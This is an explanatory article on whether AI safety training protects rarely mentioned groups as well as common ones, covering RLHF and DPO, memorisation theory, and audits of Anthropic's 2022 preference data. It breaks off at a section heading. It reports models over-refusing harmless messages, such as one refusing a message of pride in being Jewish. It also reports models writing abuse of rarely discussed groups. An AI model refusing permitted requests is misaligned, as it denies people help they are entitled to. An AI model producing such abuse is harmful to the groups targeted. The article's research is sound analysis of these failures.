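# Does AI safety training protect rare groups and topics as well as common ones?

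## Safety training, coverage and the long tail

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models given further training, part of which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and avoid unfair or abusive output. Researchers call this part safety training. Developers do it mostly by showing the model examples of hateful or dangerous requests, together with either acceptable replies or pairs of replies in which the better one is labelled.

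Coverage is how much of the range of possible prompts and responses the training data contains. No training set covers everything, and some groups, topics and languages appear constantly while others appear once or never. Where coverage is thin, there is usually a long tail of cases such as small religions, small ethnic groups and uncommon disabilities. Each is rare in the data, but together they account for a sizeable share of the people a user could ask a model to demean. Safety training may still protect these groups, or its protection may weaken as examples become rarer.

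A single abusive request, aimed at two different groups, makes the problem concrete. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote templates for such requests and changed only the group. One template asks for an invented news report that blames a group for the world's conflicts. With Jewish people in the blank, the request repeats an old antisemitic accusation that people have documented and condemned at length. With Taoists in the blank the wording is just as hostile, but English text probably contains very little about abuse of Taoists. (Khorramrouz and Levy counted refusals, not mentions, so the difference in frequency is an assumption.)

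### How developers make a chat model safe

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs web pages, books and code through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues text and does not tend to refuse requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, found almost no refusals in base models and reliable refusals in the same models after later training. A base model would therefore probably write either news report.

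Pretraining still matters for safety, because what a model knows about Jewish people, Taoists and false accusations comes largely from this stage. It can also affect how well later training lasts. In one experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two copies of Pythia, a small model, finished pretraining on 500 million tokens each, one on ordinary web text and the other on safety-related text. Both then received the same further training. The copy trained on safety-related text lost fewer of its refusals in the last stage, although it had not been consistently ahead when that stage began.

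Training next uses supervised examples, which are prompts with replies for the model to imitate. Most are ordinary questions and answers, and some pair a harmful request with a refusal. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training adds up −log *p* over the tokens of each target reply, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token, and lowers the average of these sums over all examples. The sum is large when the model gives a refusal low probability, so training adjusts the parameters to make that refusal more likely. A group that appears in three out of ten thousand examples contributes only three of the ten thousand terms in the average. If the model protects that group well, most of the protection has to come from examples about other people.

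Some safety training evidently teaches models to refuse toxic prompts well beyond those in the training set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a data mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The figure doesn't show what the remaining 5% have in common, or whether rare groups are over-represented among them.

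Imitation shows the model only good replies, whereas preference data pairs two responses to the same prompt and marks which is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and widely used collection that Anthropic made. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two replies. The researchers gave them no set definition of harm. The first batch held 42,000 comparisons, about four per conversation, or roughly 10,000 conversations. When the researchers first reviewed their workforce, about 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. The workers also chose what to ask, so an attack on Taoists could enter the collection only if a worker thought of it.

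Developers use such pairs in one of two ways. The older is to train a separate reward model, which scores each reply. If two replies differ in score by Δ, the implied probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), so a gap of 2 corresponds to about 88%. The chat model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes high-scoring replies more likely. Comparisons involving antisemitic text can teach the reward model to give the report about Jewish people a low score, but it has to extrapolate to score the report about Taoists. Bai and colleagues endorsed the scores as a guide to human preference only where prompts and replies resemble the training data.

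Data of this kind can stay in use for years. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training chat models, still takes its prompts for this stage from the helpful-and-harmless collection of 2022. A newer reward model supplies all the scores, but the prompts still lack any topics the 2022 crowdworkers left out.

The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chat model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the chat model with a frozen copy from before the stage began. If *a* is the change since then in the log-probability of the preferred response, and *b* is the change for the rejected one, DPO minimises −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)). Here σ is the same S-shaped function that turns score gaps into probabilities, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) gives an example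 of a pair. The prompt is a disguised request for hate speech, the rejected response is abusive text from a small model, and the preferred response is a refusal from Google's Gemini.

According to *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), contrasts like this teach a model "the categories of requests that warrant refusal". The difficulty is that a single contrast doesn't determine how wide those categories are. From one pair about Jewish people, a model could learn "refuse abuse of people", "refuse abuse of religious groups" or "refuse antisemitism", because all three fit the pair equally well.

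Developers also select which prompts reach the later stages. *How I Aligned Your Model* builds pairs only from prompts on which the partly trained model sometimes complies, and most harmful prompts yield no pair. In the pipeline described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), safety tasks make up 5% of one reinforcement learning stage, and the developers drop tasks that the model already handles reliably. Such selection should favour rare groups if that is where the model fails, but only when someone has written prompts about them.

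Some developers also use a written set of principles in safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training after pretraining as aiming to bring the model's behaviour into line with Claude's constitution. Paid workers still choose preferred responses and try to make the model misbehave. A principle against demeaning people covers Taoists without naming them, whereas a finite list of examples would have to include them, but the model still has to learn from particular cases how to apply the principle.

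### Two hypotheses

Brito and colleagues frame the issue as a contrast between generalised and selective safety. Let D(g) be the share of harmful requests targeting group g that a model does not fulfil, and n(g) the number of relevant examples in the model's safety data.

Under the general-rule hypothesis, the model learns something close to "do not demean any group of people". D(g) is then about the same for every group, whatever n(g) is, so even a group absent from the data gets the same protection as the rest. The model refuses to write the report about Taoists because writing it would break the rule.

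Under the separate-associations hypothesis, the model learns to refuse hostile text about Jewish people, about Black people, and so on, separately from each group's own examples. D(g) rises with n(g). For a group with no examples, D(g) is the same as if the data had contained no examples of group abuse at all, so a model trained without Taoist examples writes the report about as readily as before. In a formal model of long-tailed data from learning theory, a learner does best under some conditions by memorising rare cases one at a time, which gives this hypothesis some support in principle.

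A mixture may well be the most likely outcome. Every group would get some protection from what the training examples have in common, and groups with many examples would get more, presumably with diminishing returns. The shared protection need not be equal across groups. Examples about Buddhists might protect Taoists more than examples about wheelchair users would.

An experiment can place a model between the two extremes. The researcher measures D(g) before safety training, then after training with group g included, then after training with g held out, and computes

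(held out − before) / (included − before).

The gain in protection from training without a group's examples, divided by the gain from training with them, should be 1 if the model learns a general rule and 0 if it learns a separate association for each group. In an invented example, the protection rate for Taoists is 20% before training, 90% after training with Taoist examples and 76% after training without them. The ratio is 56/70, or 0.8, so most of the protection transfers from other examples, but some of it depends on the Taoist ones.

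Comparing groups in a finished model is much easier, but it gives much weaker evidence of whether the model learned a general rule or a separate association for each group. Separate associations also produce even protection if the safety data happens to contain equal numbers of examples for every group. Protection can also be uneven under a general rule, if the model fails to recognise a rare name as the name of a group of people, or treats an accusation against the group as a joke because nobody makes it seriously. Both of these failures come from what the model learned during pretraining rather than from the rule.

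### Four meanings of frequency

The claim that protection follows frequency is incomplete until it specifies a count, and there are at least four candidates.

Mentions in pretraining text determine how much a model can learn about a group, including the stereotypes and slurs that attackers use. Mentions in safety data are a separate count, taken from a far smaller collection that people and models assemble deliberately. In either collection, a group can appear as the target of harm, as in the request for the news report, or in a harmless context, such as a question about its festivals.

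A group can be common by some counts and rare by others. French people, for example, are surely mentioned very often in pretraining text. Suppose that a safety dataset mentions them 500 times, 490 times in harmless questions about travel and history and 10 times as the target of abuse. They would then be common in pretraining text, in safety data and in harmless contexts, but rare as a target. If the examples that matter are those in which somebody attacks the group, a model could protect French people poorly despite all the other mentions. Khorramrouz and Levy found that French people, Americans and Canadians were among the nationalities that 2024 models least often refused to abuse. Among religions, they found the lowest refusal for Taoists, who are presumably rare by all four counts. Groups with very different frequencies can therefore get similar results, and nobody can tell which frequency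 affects refusal without the actual counts.

Safety training can also lead a model to refuse harmless messages that mention a group. When a group's name appears in safety data almost only inside hateful requests, the easiest pattern for a model to learn is to refuse any message containing the name. A model that relies on this pattern will block the abusive news report, but it will also turn away some of the people the refusal is meant to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report what looks like an example. Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, refused to engage with a message whose writer expressed love for the Jewish people and pride in being Jewish. Harmless training examples containing the same name would weaken the pattern.

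### How researchers measure protection

The **defence rate** is the share of harmful requests that a model does not fulfil. The **harmful compliance rate** is the share that it answers with unsafe content, so the two add up to 100% when measured on the same requests with the same judge. Both a refusal and a reply that engages with the request safely, for instance by rebutting an accusation in it, count as defences. Brito and colleagues score an abusive report as a failure even if it starts with a disclaimer. **Over-refusal** is the refusal of harmless requests, which researchers report as a share of all harmless requests. **Disparity** is the spread of a safety measure across groups within one model. Brito and colleagues measure it as the standard deviation of the defence rate.

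Suppose three invented models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests about each of two groups, and their only defence is to refuse.

| Model | Defence rate, much-discussed group | Defence rate, rarely discussed group | Average harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal | Disparity | Share of all requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% | 20% | 40% | 15 points | 60% |
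| B | 92% | 88% | 10% | 3% | 2 points | 46.5% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 90% | 1% | 0 points | 5.5% |

Model A refuses more than model B and protects people less. It refuses many harmless requests but still writes the abusive text about the rarely discussed group 35 times in 100. Real models can behave this way. Across 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) released between 2023 and early 2025, Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.032). Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in one test and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. On the same test, Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

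A disparity figure means little without the average defence rate, because a model that protects nobody, like Model C, has no disparity. Brito and colleagues call this artificial parity. The smallest Qwen model they tested came close to it, with a defence rate of about 2% for every group.

Overall rates are a sensible way to compare models, but they can also hide failures on rare groups and topics. If 2% of a test's prompts concern one rare group, a model can fail half of those prompts and still score 99%. Anthropic gives overall rates for Claude Fable 5.1 across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless requests.

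Raw refusal rates also mislead because test sets mention some groups mostly in toxic prompts and others mostly in harmless ones. For example, a model might refuse 80% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. Its refusal rate would be 72.5% for a group whose prompts are 90% toxic and 27.5% for one whose prompts are 30% toxic, even though it treats both groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by computing the rates for toxic and harmless prompts separately, then combining them using the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts for every group.

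Studies at this scale also usually rely on another language model to judge which replies are unsafe. The two judge models that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (*r* = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (*r* = 0.356). One judge put the harmful compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11%, the other at 1.12%. Most of the harmful compliance rates that Al Hasan and Biswas quote for individual groups are below 1%, so the difference between two groups can be smaller than the difference between the two judges.

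## What learning theory predicts for rare groups and topics

Learning theory can support either hypothesis, depending on whether the right answer for one group helps to predict the right answer for another. The case for separate associations began with a puzzle in image recognition. Under the standard theory, fitting the training data too closely was a mistake, yet the best classifiers fitted nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones, and did much worse on new images. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proved that when data has a long tail of rare cases, a learning algorithm may have to fit it this closely to get near the lowest possible error.

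### Why memorising rare examples pays

Feldman models data as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, viewing angle and background. Every member of a subpopulation has the same correct label, and the algorithm has to learn the labels from *n* examples. In safety training, one subpopulation could be abusive requests about Taoists, with "refuse" as the label. The algorithm may start with rough information about how frequencies are distributed, but not about which subpopulations are common.

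Memorisation here means how much a model's chance of predicting an example's label correctly depends on having trained on that example. If the model is correct in 95% of training runs that include the example and in 10% of runs that leave it out, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.85. If the model is correct just as often without the example, the score is zero.

Memorising an example that appeared only once is worthwhile if its subpopulation is likely to turn up again. Feldman discusses a mixture in which half of all cases come from subpopulations with frequency 1/*n* and half from subpopulations with frequency 1/*n*², where *n* is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, there are 500 subpopulations that each supply one case in a thousand, and 500,000 that each supply one in a million. About 184 of the one-in-a-thousand subpopulations will appear exactly once in the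 training data, along with about 500 of the one-in-a-million ones. Memorising the 184 would noticeably reduce errors on new cases, while memorising the 500 would have almost no effect. But the two kinds can't be distinguished after a single appearance, so the best option is to memorise them all.

The theorem gives the cost of not doing so:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

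τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E is the average over its possible values. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. Each time the model gets one of these single examples wrong, its expected error rate therefore rises by about the subpopulation's expected share of future cases.

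Feldman calculates this for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are each the only one from their subpopulation. If there are two possible labels and the algorithm guesses on these examples, guessing adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points, to an error rate that can't go below 8.5% anyway.

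Avoiding memorisation hurts performance this much only because many subpopulations have frequencies near 1/*n*. If none did, nearly all examples seen only once would come from subpopulations too rare to affect it much. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025), a study of image-generating models, likewise finds that avoiding memorisation does little harm to performance when frequencies have no heavy tail.

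Limiting memorisation, for example with a privacy safeguard or a penalty that keeps the model simple, can reduce accuracy more for smaller groups than for larger ones. In one of Feldman's calculations, two groups each contain 5,000 subpopulations, and the algorithm gets 50,000 examples from the larger group and 10,000 from the smaller. Capping the memorisation score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller.

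Memorising a single example is risky if its label might be wrong. The theorem still holds with some wrong labels, but a learner loses less by ignoring an example when its label is less trustworthy. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, warn that methods for suppressing noisy examples can also discard unusual but valid ones. Both problems can affect safety data. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers no set definition of harm, so one worker's odd choice could be the dataset's only evidence about a group.

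### How much a random sample misses

A developer can't tell from a dataset alone which groups are missing, but can estimate how often requests about them will come up. The Good–Turing estimate of this frequency, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, is the number of groups that appear exactly once divided by the total number of examples. If 300 targets of abuse each appear exactly once in a dataset of 10,000 requests, about 3% of new requests should concern a target that isn't in the dataset.

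To see why this works, take a kind with frequency *p*. It appears exactly once among *n* examples with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(n−1). Adding these probabilities over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(n−1), which is also the expected share of cases that belong to kinds missing from a sample of *n* − 1 examples. For a large dataset, this share is practically the same as for a sample of *n*.

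Now suppose a safety dataset contains 42,000 harmlessness conversations, and people target a particular group in one of every 50,000 such conversations. The expected number of conversations about the group is 42,000/50,000, or 0.84. The chance that the dataset contains none is (1 − 1/50,000)^42,000, or about 43%. The chance of exactly one is 36%, and the chance of two or more is 21%.

One missing group would hardly affect a model's average safety, but there could be a thousand such groups, together making up 2% of all requests. The table shows how many of them a random sample would miss.

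| Conversations in the dataset | Groups with no example | Groups with one example | Groups with two or more | Share of all new requests aimed at a missing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 820 | about 160 | about 20 | 1.6% |
| 42,000 | about 430 | about 360 | about 210 | 0.9% |
| 230,000 | about 10 | about 50 | about 940 | 0.02% |

The Good–Turing method lets us estimate the last column without knowing the true frequencies. In the 42,000-conversation dataset, about 363 groups appear once, which gives an estimate of 0.9% (363/42,000) if every other target in the data appears many times. A model that failed on every request about a missing group would lose less than one percentage point of its overall defence rate.

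The first batch that Bai and colleagues collected is closer to the 10,000 row, because its 42,000 comparisons came from about 10,000 conversations, and comparisons from one conversation usually concern the same target. A few workers also wrote most of the early data. If each returned to favourite targets, the sample would miss even more groups than independent random draws would. Deliberately writing one conversation for each of the thousand groups would cover them all, whereas a random sample of 230,000 would still miss about ten.

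Gaps in the training data do less damage when the missing answers follow a pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate the share that a language model never saw. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because other people's birthdays don't help to predict a new one. Spelling does follow patterns, so models rarely make spelling mistakes. The question for safety is whether refusals also follow a pattern, so that a model trained to refuse to write abuse of other groups will also refuse to write abuse of Taoists.

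### When one rule covers every group

In Feldman's theorem, the once-seen examples add to the algorithm's error only when it gets them wrong. If it can work out their labels from the rest of the data, they add no error and it doesn't need to memorise them. The added error is large when labels are hard to predict from one another, as they would be if a coin toss had decided each one. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove related results for data made of independent subpopulations. They call independence a significant simplification for natural language, but expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it.

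For requests to demean people, the independence assumption looks plainly wrong, because the correct response to the invented news report is the same whether it blames Jewish people, Taoists or wheelchair users. Roughly 430 groups have no example among 42,000 conversations. If a coin toss decided whether a model should refuse abuse of each group, the model would get about 215 of these groups wrong, whatever it had learned about other groups. If the correct answer is always to refuse, a model that has learned the general rule gets none of the 430 wrong.

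Even when a rule is available, training may instead learn a separate response to each name. A small linear model shows what can affect which of the two it learns. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study an algorithm that chooses, among all the weights that fit the data best, those with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model step by step, reaches this solution if every weight starts at zero.

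In an invented safety problem, this algorithm scores each request by adding a weight for demeaning content, if there is any, to a weight for the group's name. The target score is 1 for requests to refuse and 0 for requests to answer. If the training data contains only demeaning requests, about *K* different groups, the algorithm gives demeaning content a weight of *K*/(*K* + 1) and each name a weight of 1/(*K* + 1). A demeaning request about a new group then scores 0.5 after training on one group, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after ninety-nine. Adding more demeaning requests about the same groups doesn't change these scores.

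The same weights also produce a little over-refusal, because a harmless message about a trained group scores 1/(*K* + 1) instead of 0. Adding harmless messages about the same groups, with a target of 0, removes both problems. The names' weights fall to zero, the weight for demeaning content rises to 1, and a new group gets full protection. In this toy model, both problems depend on how many different groups the data covers and whether it also includes harmless messages about them.

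Zhou and colleagues prove more general results for linear models. Even when a feature appears only once in training, the algorithm usually learns its weight correctly, apart from any noise in the label. It can then handle combinations of features that never appeared together. A feature that never appears gets a weight of zero, which is right for a group's name only if the correct response doesn't depend on the group.

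Not all neural networks combine what they learn this way. Zhou and colleagues trained small image networks to add up the values of three handwritten characters. Ten unusual characters each appeared once in training, and the test items contained two of them together. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had a test loss of 0.14 to 0.18. A network that mixed the images together from the first layer onward also fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its test loss was about 23. Language models are much larger and have a different design, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two they resemble.

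A language model can protect every group with one rule only if four conditions hold. It must have learned in pretraining that a rare name refers to a group of people. It must represent demeaning content in much the same way whoever the target is, which researchers can check by inspecting its internals. The safety data must include enough different groups, and enough harmless mentions of them, that "refuse abuse" fits the data better than "refuse these names". Finally, the correct answer must be the same for every group.

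That last condition holds for open abuse but not for abuse that relies on particular facts. Whether a nickname is a slur for a small ethnic group is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday, and a model that has never seen the slur can't work it out from slurs for other groups. The theory therefore suggests that protection should carry over to rare groups much better when a request is openly hostile than when the insult is coded. In the coded case, the gap is more likely to be in the pretraining text than in the safety data.

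### Coverage in preference training

In Feldman's model, each case has one correct label, but a chat model can give an enormous number of responses to a single prompt. Theorists who study preference training therefore look at how well the training pairs cover those responses.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure this with a coverage coefficient in *The Importance of Online Data*. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the trained model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) the same probability for the starting model. In their analysis, the starting model also generates the responses that people compare. The coefficient is the largest value of π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*) over all prompts and responses. If the trained model gives some response 30% of the time and the starting model gave it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 300. A large ratio means the trained model often produces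 something that the comparisons barely included.

Under global coverage, a single limit on this ratio holds for every model that training could produce, while under local coverage it holds only for models close to the starting model. Closeness here means a small KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the trained model generates.

DPO needs global coverage because its loss leaves out responses that are in no pair. For example, the starting model might refuse the request for a news report half the time and write the report half the time, with every pair comparing these two responses. After training, one model might refuse 75% of the time and write the report 25% of the time. Another might refuse 60% of the time, write the report 20%, and give a third response, which is in no pair, the other 20%. Both models are three times as likely to refuse as to write the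 report, so their DPO loss is identical, even if the third response is worse than the report. Song and colleagues use a similar three-response example to prove that without global coverage a model can fit the preference data well and still do arbitrarily badly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method with a separate reward model, usually includes a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty applies to responses that the model generates during training, including those that appear in no pair. Song and colleagues show that if all reward scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the divergence can't exceed 2*R*/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. RLHF therefore needs only local coverage. For both methods, the shortfall from the best possible model is at most proportional to the coverage coefficient times the square root of the average squared error in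 the learned reward. The local coefficient is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller, but it can still be large.

Adding such a penalty to DPO helped in practice when Song and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise text. The penalty cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The experiment did not test safety. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, advises against using DPO at all when the preference data covers the possible answers poorly.

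The result of RLHF also depends on the starting model. In theory, RLHF multiplies the starting odds between two responses by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. Suppose that Δ/β is 2 and that the starting model writes an abusive report about some group 99% of the time. The odds in favour of the report fall from 99 to 1 to about 13 to 1, so even the ideal RLHF model still writes it 93% of the time. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the ideal RLHF model prefers the responses that people prefer. When it doesn't, a model can keep lowering its DPO loss while still favouring the responses that people rejected. This seems most likely to happen with groups that the starting model readily abuses.

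### Why the number of pairs can matter

DPO can be unreliable even with good coverage, because the result can also depend on how many preference pairs there are of each type. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO moves the model toward the closest match to people's true preferences that it can represent, with each comparison weighted by its number of pairs. If the model can represent the true preferences exactly, the counts don't matter. But a real model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it can usually only approximate those preferences, and the most frequent comparisons have the most influence on the approximation.

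Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model starts by giving them equal probability, but it has only one adjustable number, and raising the probability of the response worth 2 lowers the probability of the response worth 3. If nearly all the pairs compare the responses worth 2 and 1, DPO makes the response worth 2 more likely. The best response then becomes less likely and the average reward falls, even with unlimited data and a starting model that covers every response equally.

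The result applies fairly directly to rare groups, because the counts are separate for each prompt. Suppose the data has 500 preference pairs about Jewish people and one about Taoists, and a model can't fit both sets well. DPO will then mostly fit the 500, unless the developer gives rare groups extra weight. If one rule fits both sets, the imbalance does no harm.

### From rare responses to rare prompts

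The coverage theorems do not apply directly to rare groups, because they mainly concern unusual responses to a prompt rather than unusual prompts. The right response to an abusive request about Taoists is an ordinary refusal, and safety data contains many of these. Response coverage could therefore be excellent even if no prompt in the data mentions Taoists.

A guarantee that averages over prompts can also allow large errors on rare ones. Suppose the average squared error of a learned reward is only 0.0001. If all of the error falls on one group that appears in one of every 50,000 prompts, the squared error for that group is 0.0001 × 50,000, or 5. Its scores could then be off by more than 2 points, enough to turn an even choice into an 88% preference. The guarantee would still hold, because prompts this rare add so little to the average.

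The effect of training on cases missing from the data depends on how much they have in common with cases in the data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, present a theorem in which a DPO update leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the response is absent from the data. The theorem doesn't hold for every model. Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 responses, each described by the same 16 features, and trained with DPO and with reinforcement learning on pairs involving only 50 of them. Both methods made the best response more likely, although it was in none of the pairs. Without the shared features, DPO could raise the probability of unseen responses, good or bad.

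The same reasoning should extend to prompts, although the simulation didn't include any. Training would cover an abusive request about Taoists if the model represents it through features that training has already dealt with, such as hostility towards a religious group. RLHF has a practical advantage because a developer can add prompts about rare groups and use the reward model to score the replies, without collecting new preference labels. But if its training data includes no comparisons about those groups, the accuracy of the reward model's scores depends on how well it generalises from other groups.

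## What audits of safety training data have found

Whether a model can learn to apply the same rule to every group depends partly on its safety data. Outsiders can check that data only if the developer has published it. Anthropic published its helpful-and-harmless dataset in 2022, and by 2024 developers had used it to train more than 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first outside audit of a preference dataset.

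### Identity terms in Anthropic's 2022 data

About 73% of the pairs are "helpful" pairs, in which crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better reply. The rest are "harmless" pairs from red-teaming conversations, in which the less harmful reply is marked as preferred. Bai and colleagues left harm undefined, hoping that workers' different intuitions would make the data more varied. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup, and the dataset gives these conversations equal weight. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

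Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms from a list in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). "Old", "young" and "American" are over-represented in the helpful part. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, where most prompts are attempts to provoke the model.

Only about 4% of the training pairs mention any of the 50 terms. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every prompt containing one of them for a training experiment, the training set shrank from 160,800 pairs to 154,076. If each conversation supplies about four pairs, as in the first batch that Bai and colleagues collected, the 6,724 removed pairs come from roughly 1,700 conversations. Everyday words such as "old" and "American" probably account for many of those conversations, leaving few that mention small religions or uncommon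 disabilities.

Counts like these are only a rough guide to who is under attack. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* that a term list misses coded language, such as "international bankers" in antisemitic conspiracy theories. It can also pick up words that have nothing to do with identity. Majority groups are also hard to count because writers tend to say "the gay man" but just "the man" when they mean a straight one. A list of 50 terms also gives no information about groups it leaves out.

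### When a name appears mostly in hostile text

The contexts in which a group's name appears can matter as much as how often it appears. Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

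The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the test comments were toxic. If the training set had the same proportion, roughly 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The word alone was therefore a good clue to the label. This type of classifier can use context, but the data contained too few harmless uses of the word to penalise it for ignoring context.

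Dixon and colleagues fixed much of this by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to contain the terms with the most lopsided counts. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, with different identity terms filled in. The chance that a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered it to 94.6%, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Harmless mentions helped in the same way in the linear model of refusal.

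A rare term can be more overrepresented in toxic comments than a common one. "Queer" appeared in 0.06% of all comments and 0.30% of toxic ones, a fivefold difference, while "black" appeared in 0.60% and 0.70%. For the rarest terms, though, the ratios are based on only a few comments, so they are unreliable even when calculated from the whole dataset. "Bisexual", for example, appeared in 0.01% of toxic comments, which is about one comment in a set of this size.

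Anthropic's dataset could similarly cause over-refusal in chat models, because "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in its harmless part. Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by training models on the copy without identity terms. A group that never appears in the data should not be affected by this kind of over-refusal, because a model has no hostile text to associate with the group's name. But the data also has no examples about that group to teach a model to refuse abuse of it.

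### The quality of the preferred replies

A pair in the harmless part doesn't necessarily show the model a good refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues developed a set of categories from 400 conversations, then sorted a random tenth of the harmless part, about 4,200 conversations, by the reply that the workers had preferred. Only 11.8% of these replies were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or saying it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. In one pair, a user wants to frame a homeless man for murder, and the preferred reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead.

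These labels involve a good deal of judgement. Each conversation got one label from one researcher. When the researchers labelled 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which with these categories means the two labels matched about 70% of the time. The share of conversations in each category stayed much the same, so the shares are more reliable than any single label.

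A pair of harmful replies can still teach a model that one is worse than the other. But a common training method, which Chehbouni and colleagues also used, first trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, including the harmful ones.

Poor replies should do the most damage where examples are scarce. A group with 1,000 pairs would still have about 118 acceptable replies. A group with eight pairs has a 37% chance of having none (0.882⁸), and a group with one pair has an 88% chance. These figures assume that reply quality doesn't depend on the group and that pairs are independent. Pairs from the same conversation probably resemble each other, so the true risk for a group with eight pairs is likely higher.

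Developers can remove bad pairs, but this reduces coverage. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, combined the single-turn part of Anthropic's dataset with PKU-SafeRLHF, another public preference dataset. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to keep only pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. The main problem in PKU-SafeRLHF was that 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe. In Anthropic's data, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe, but this is less of a problem than it seems, because the single-turn part has more pairs than the entire harmless part and so must include many helpful pairs, where both replies would normally be safe.

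Filtering this severe could easily remove every example about a rare group. Kumar and colleagues break down the filtered data by type of harm, but not by target group.

### Which kinds of harm the data covers

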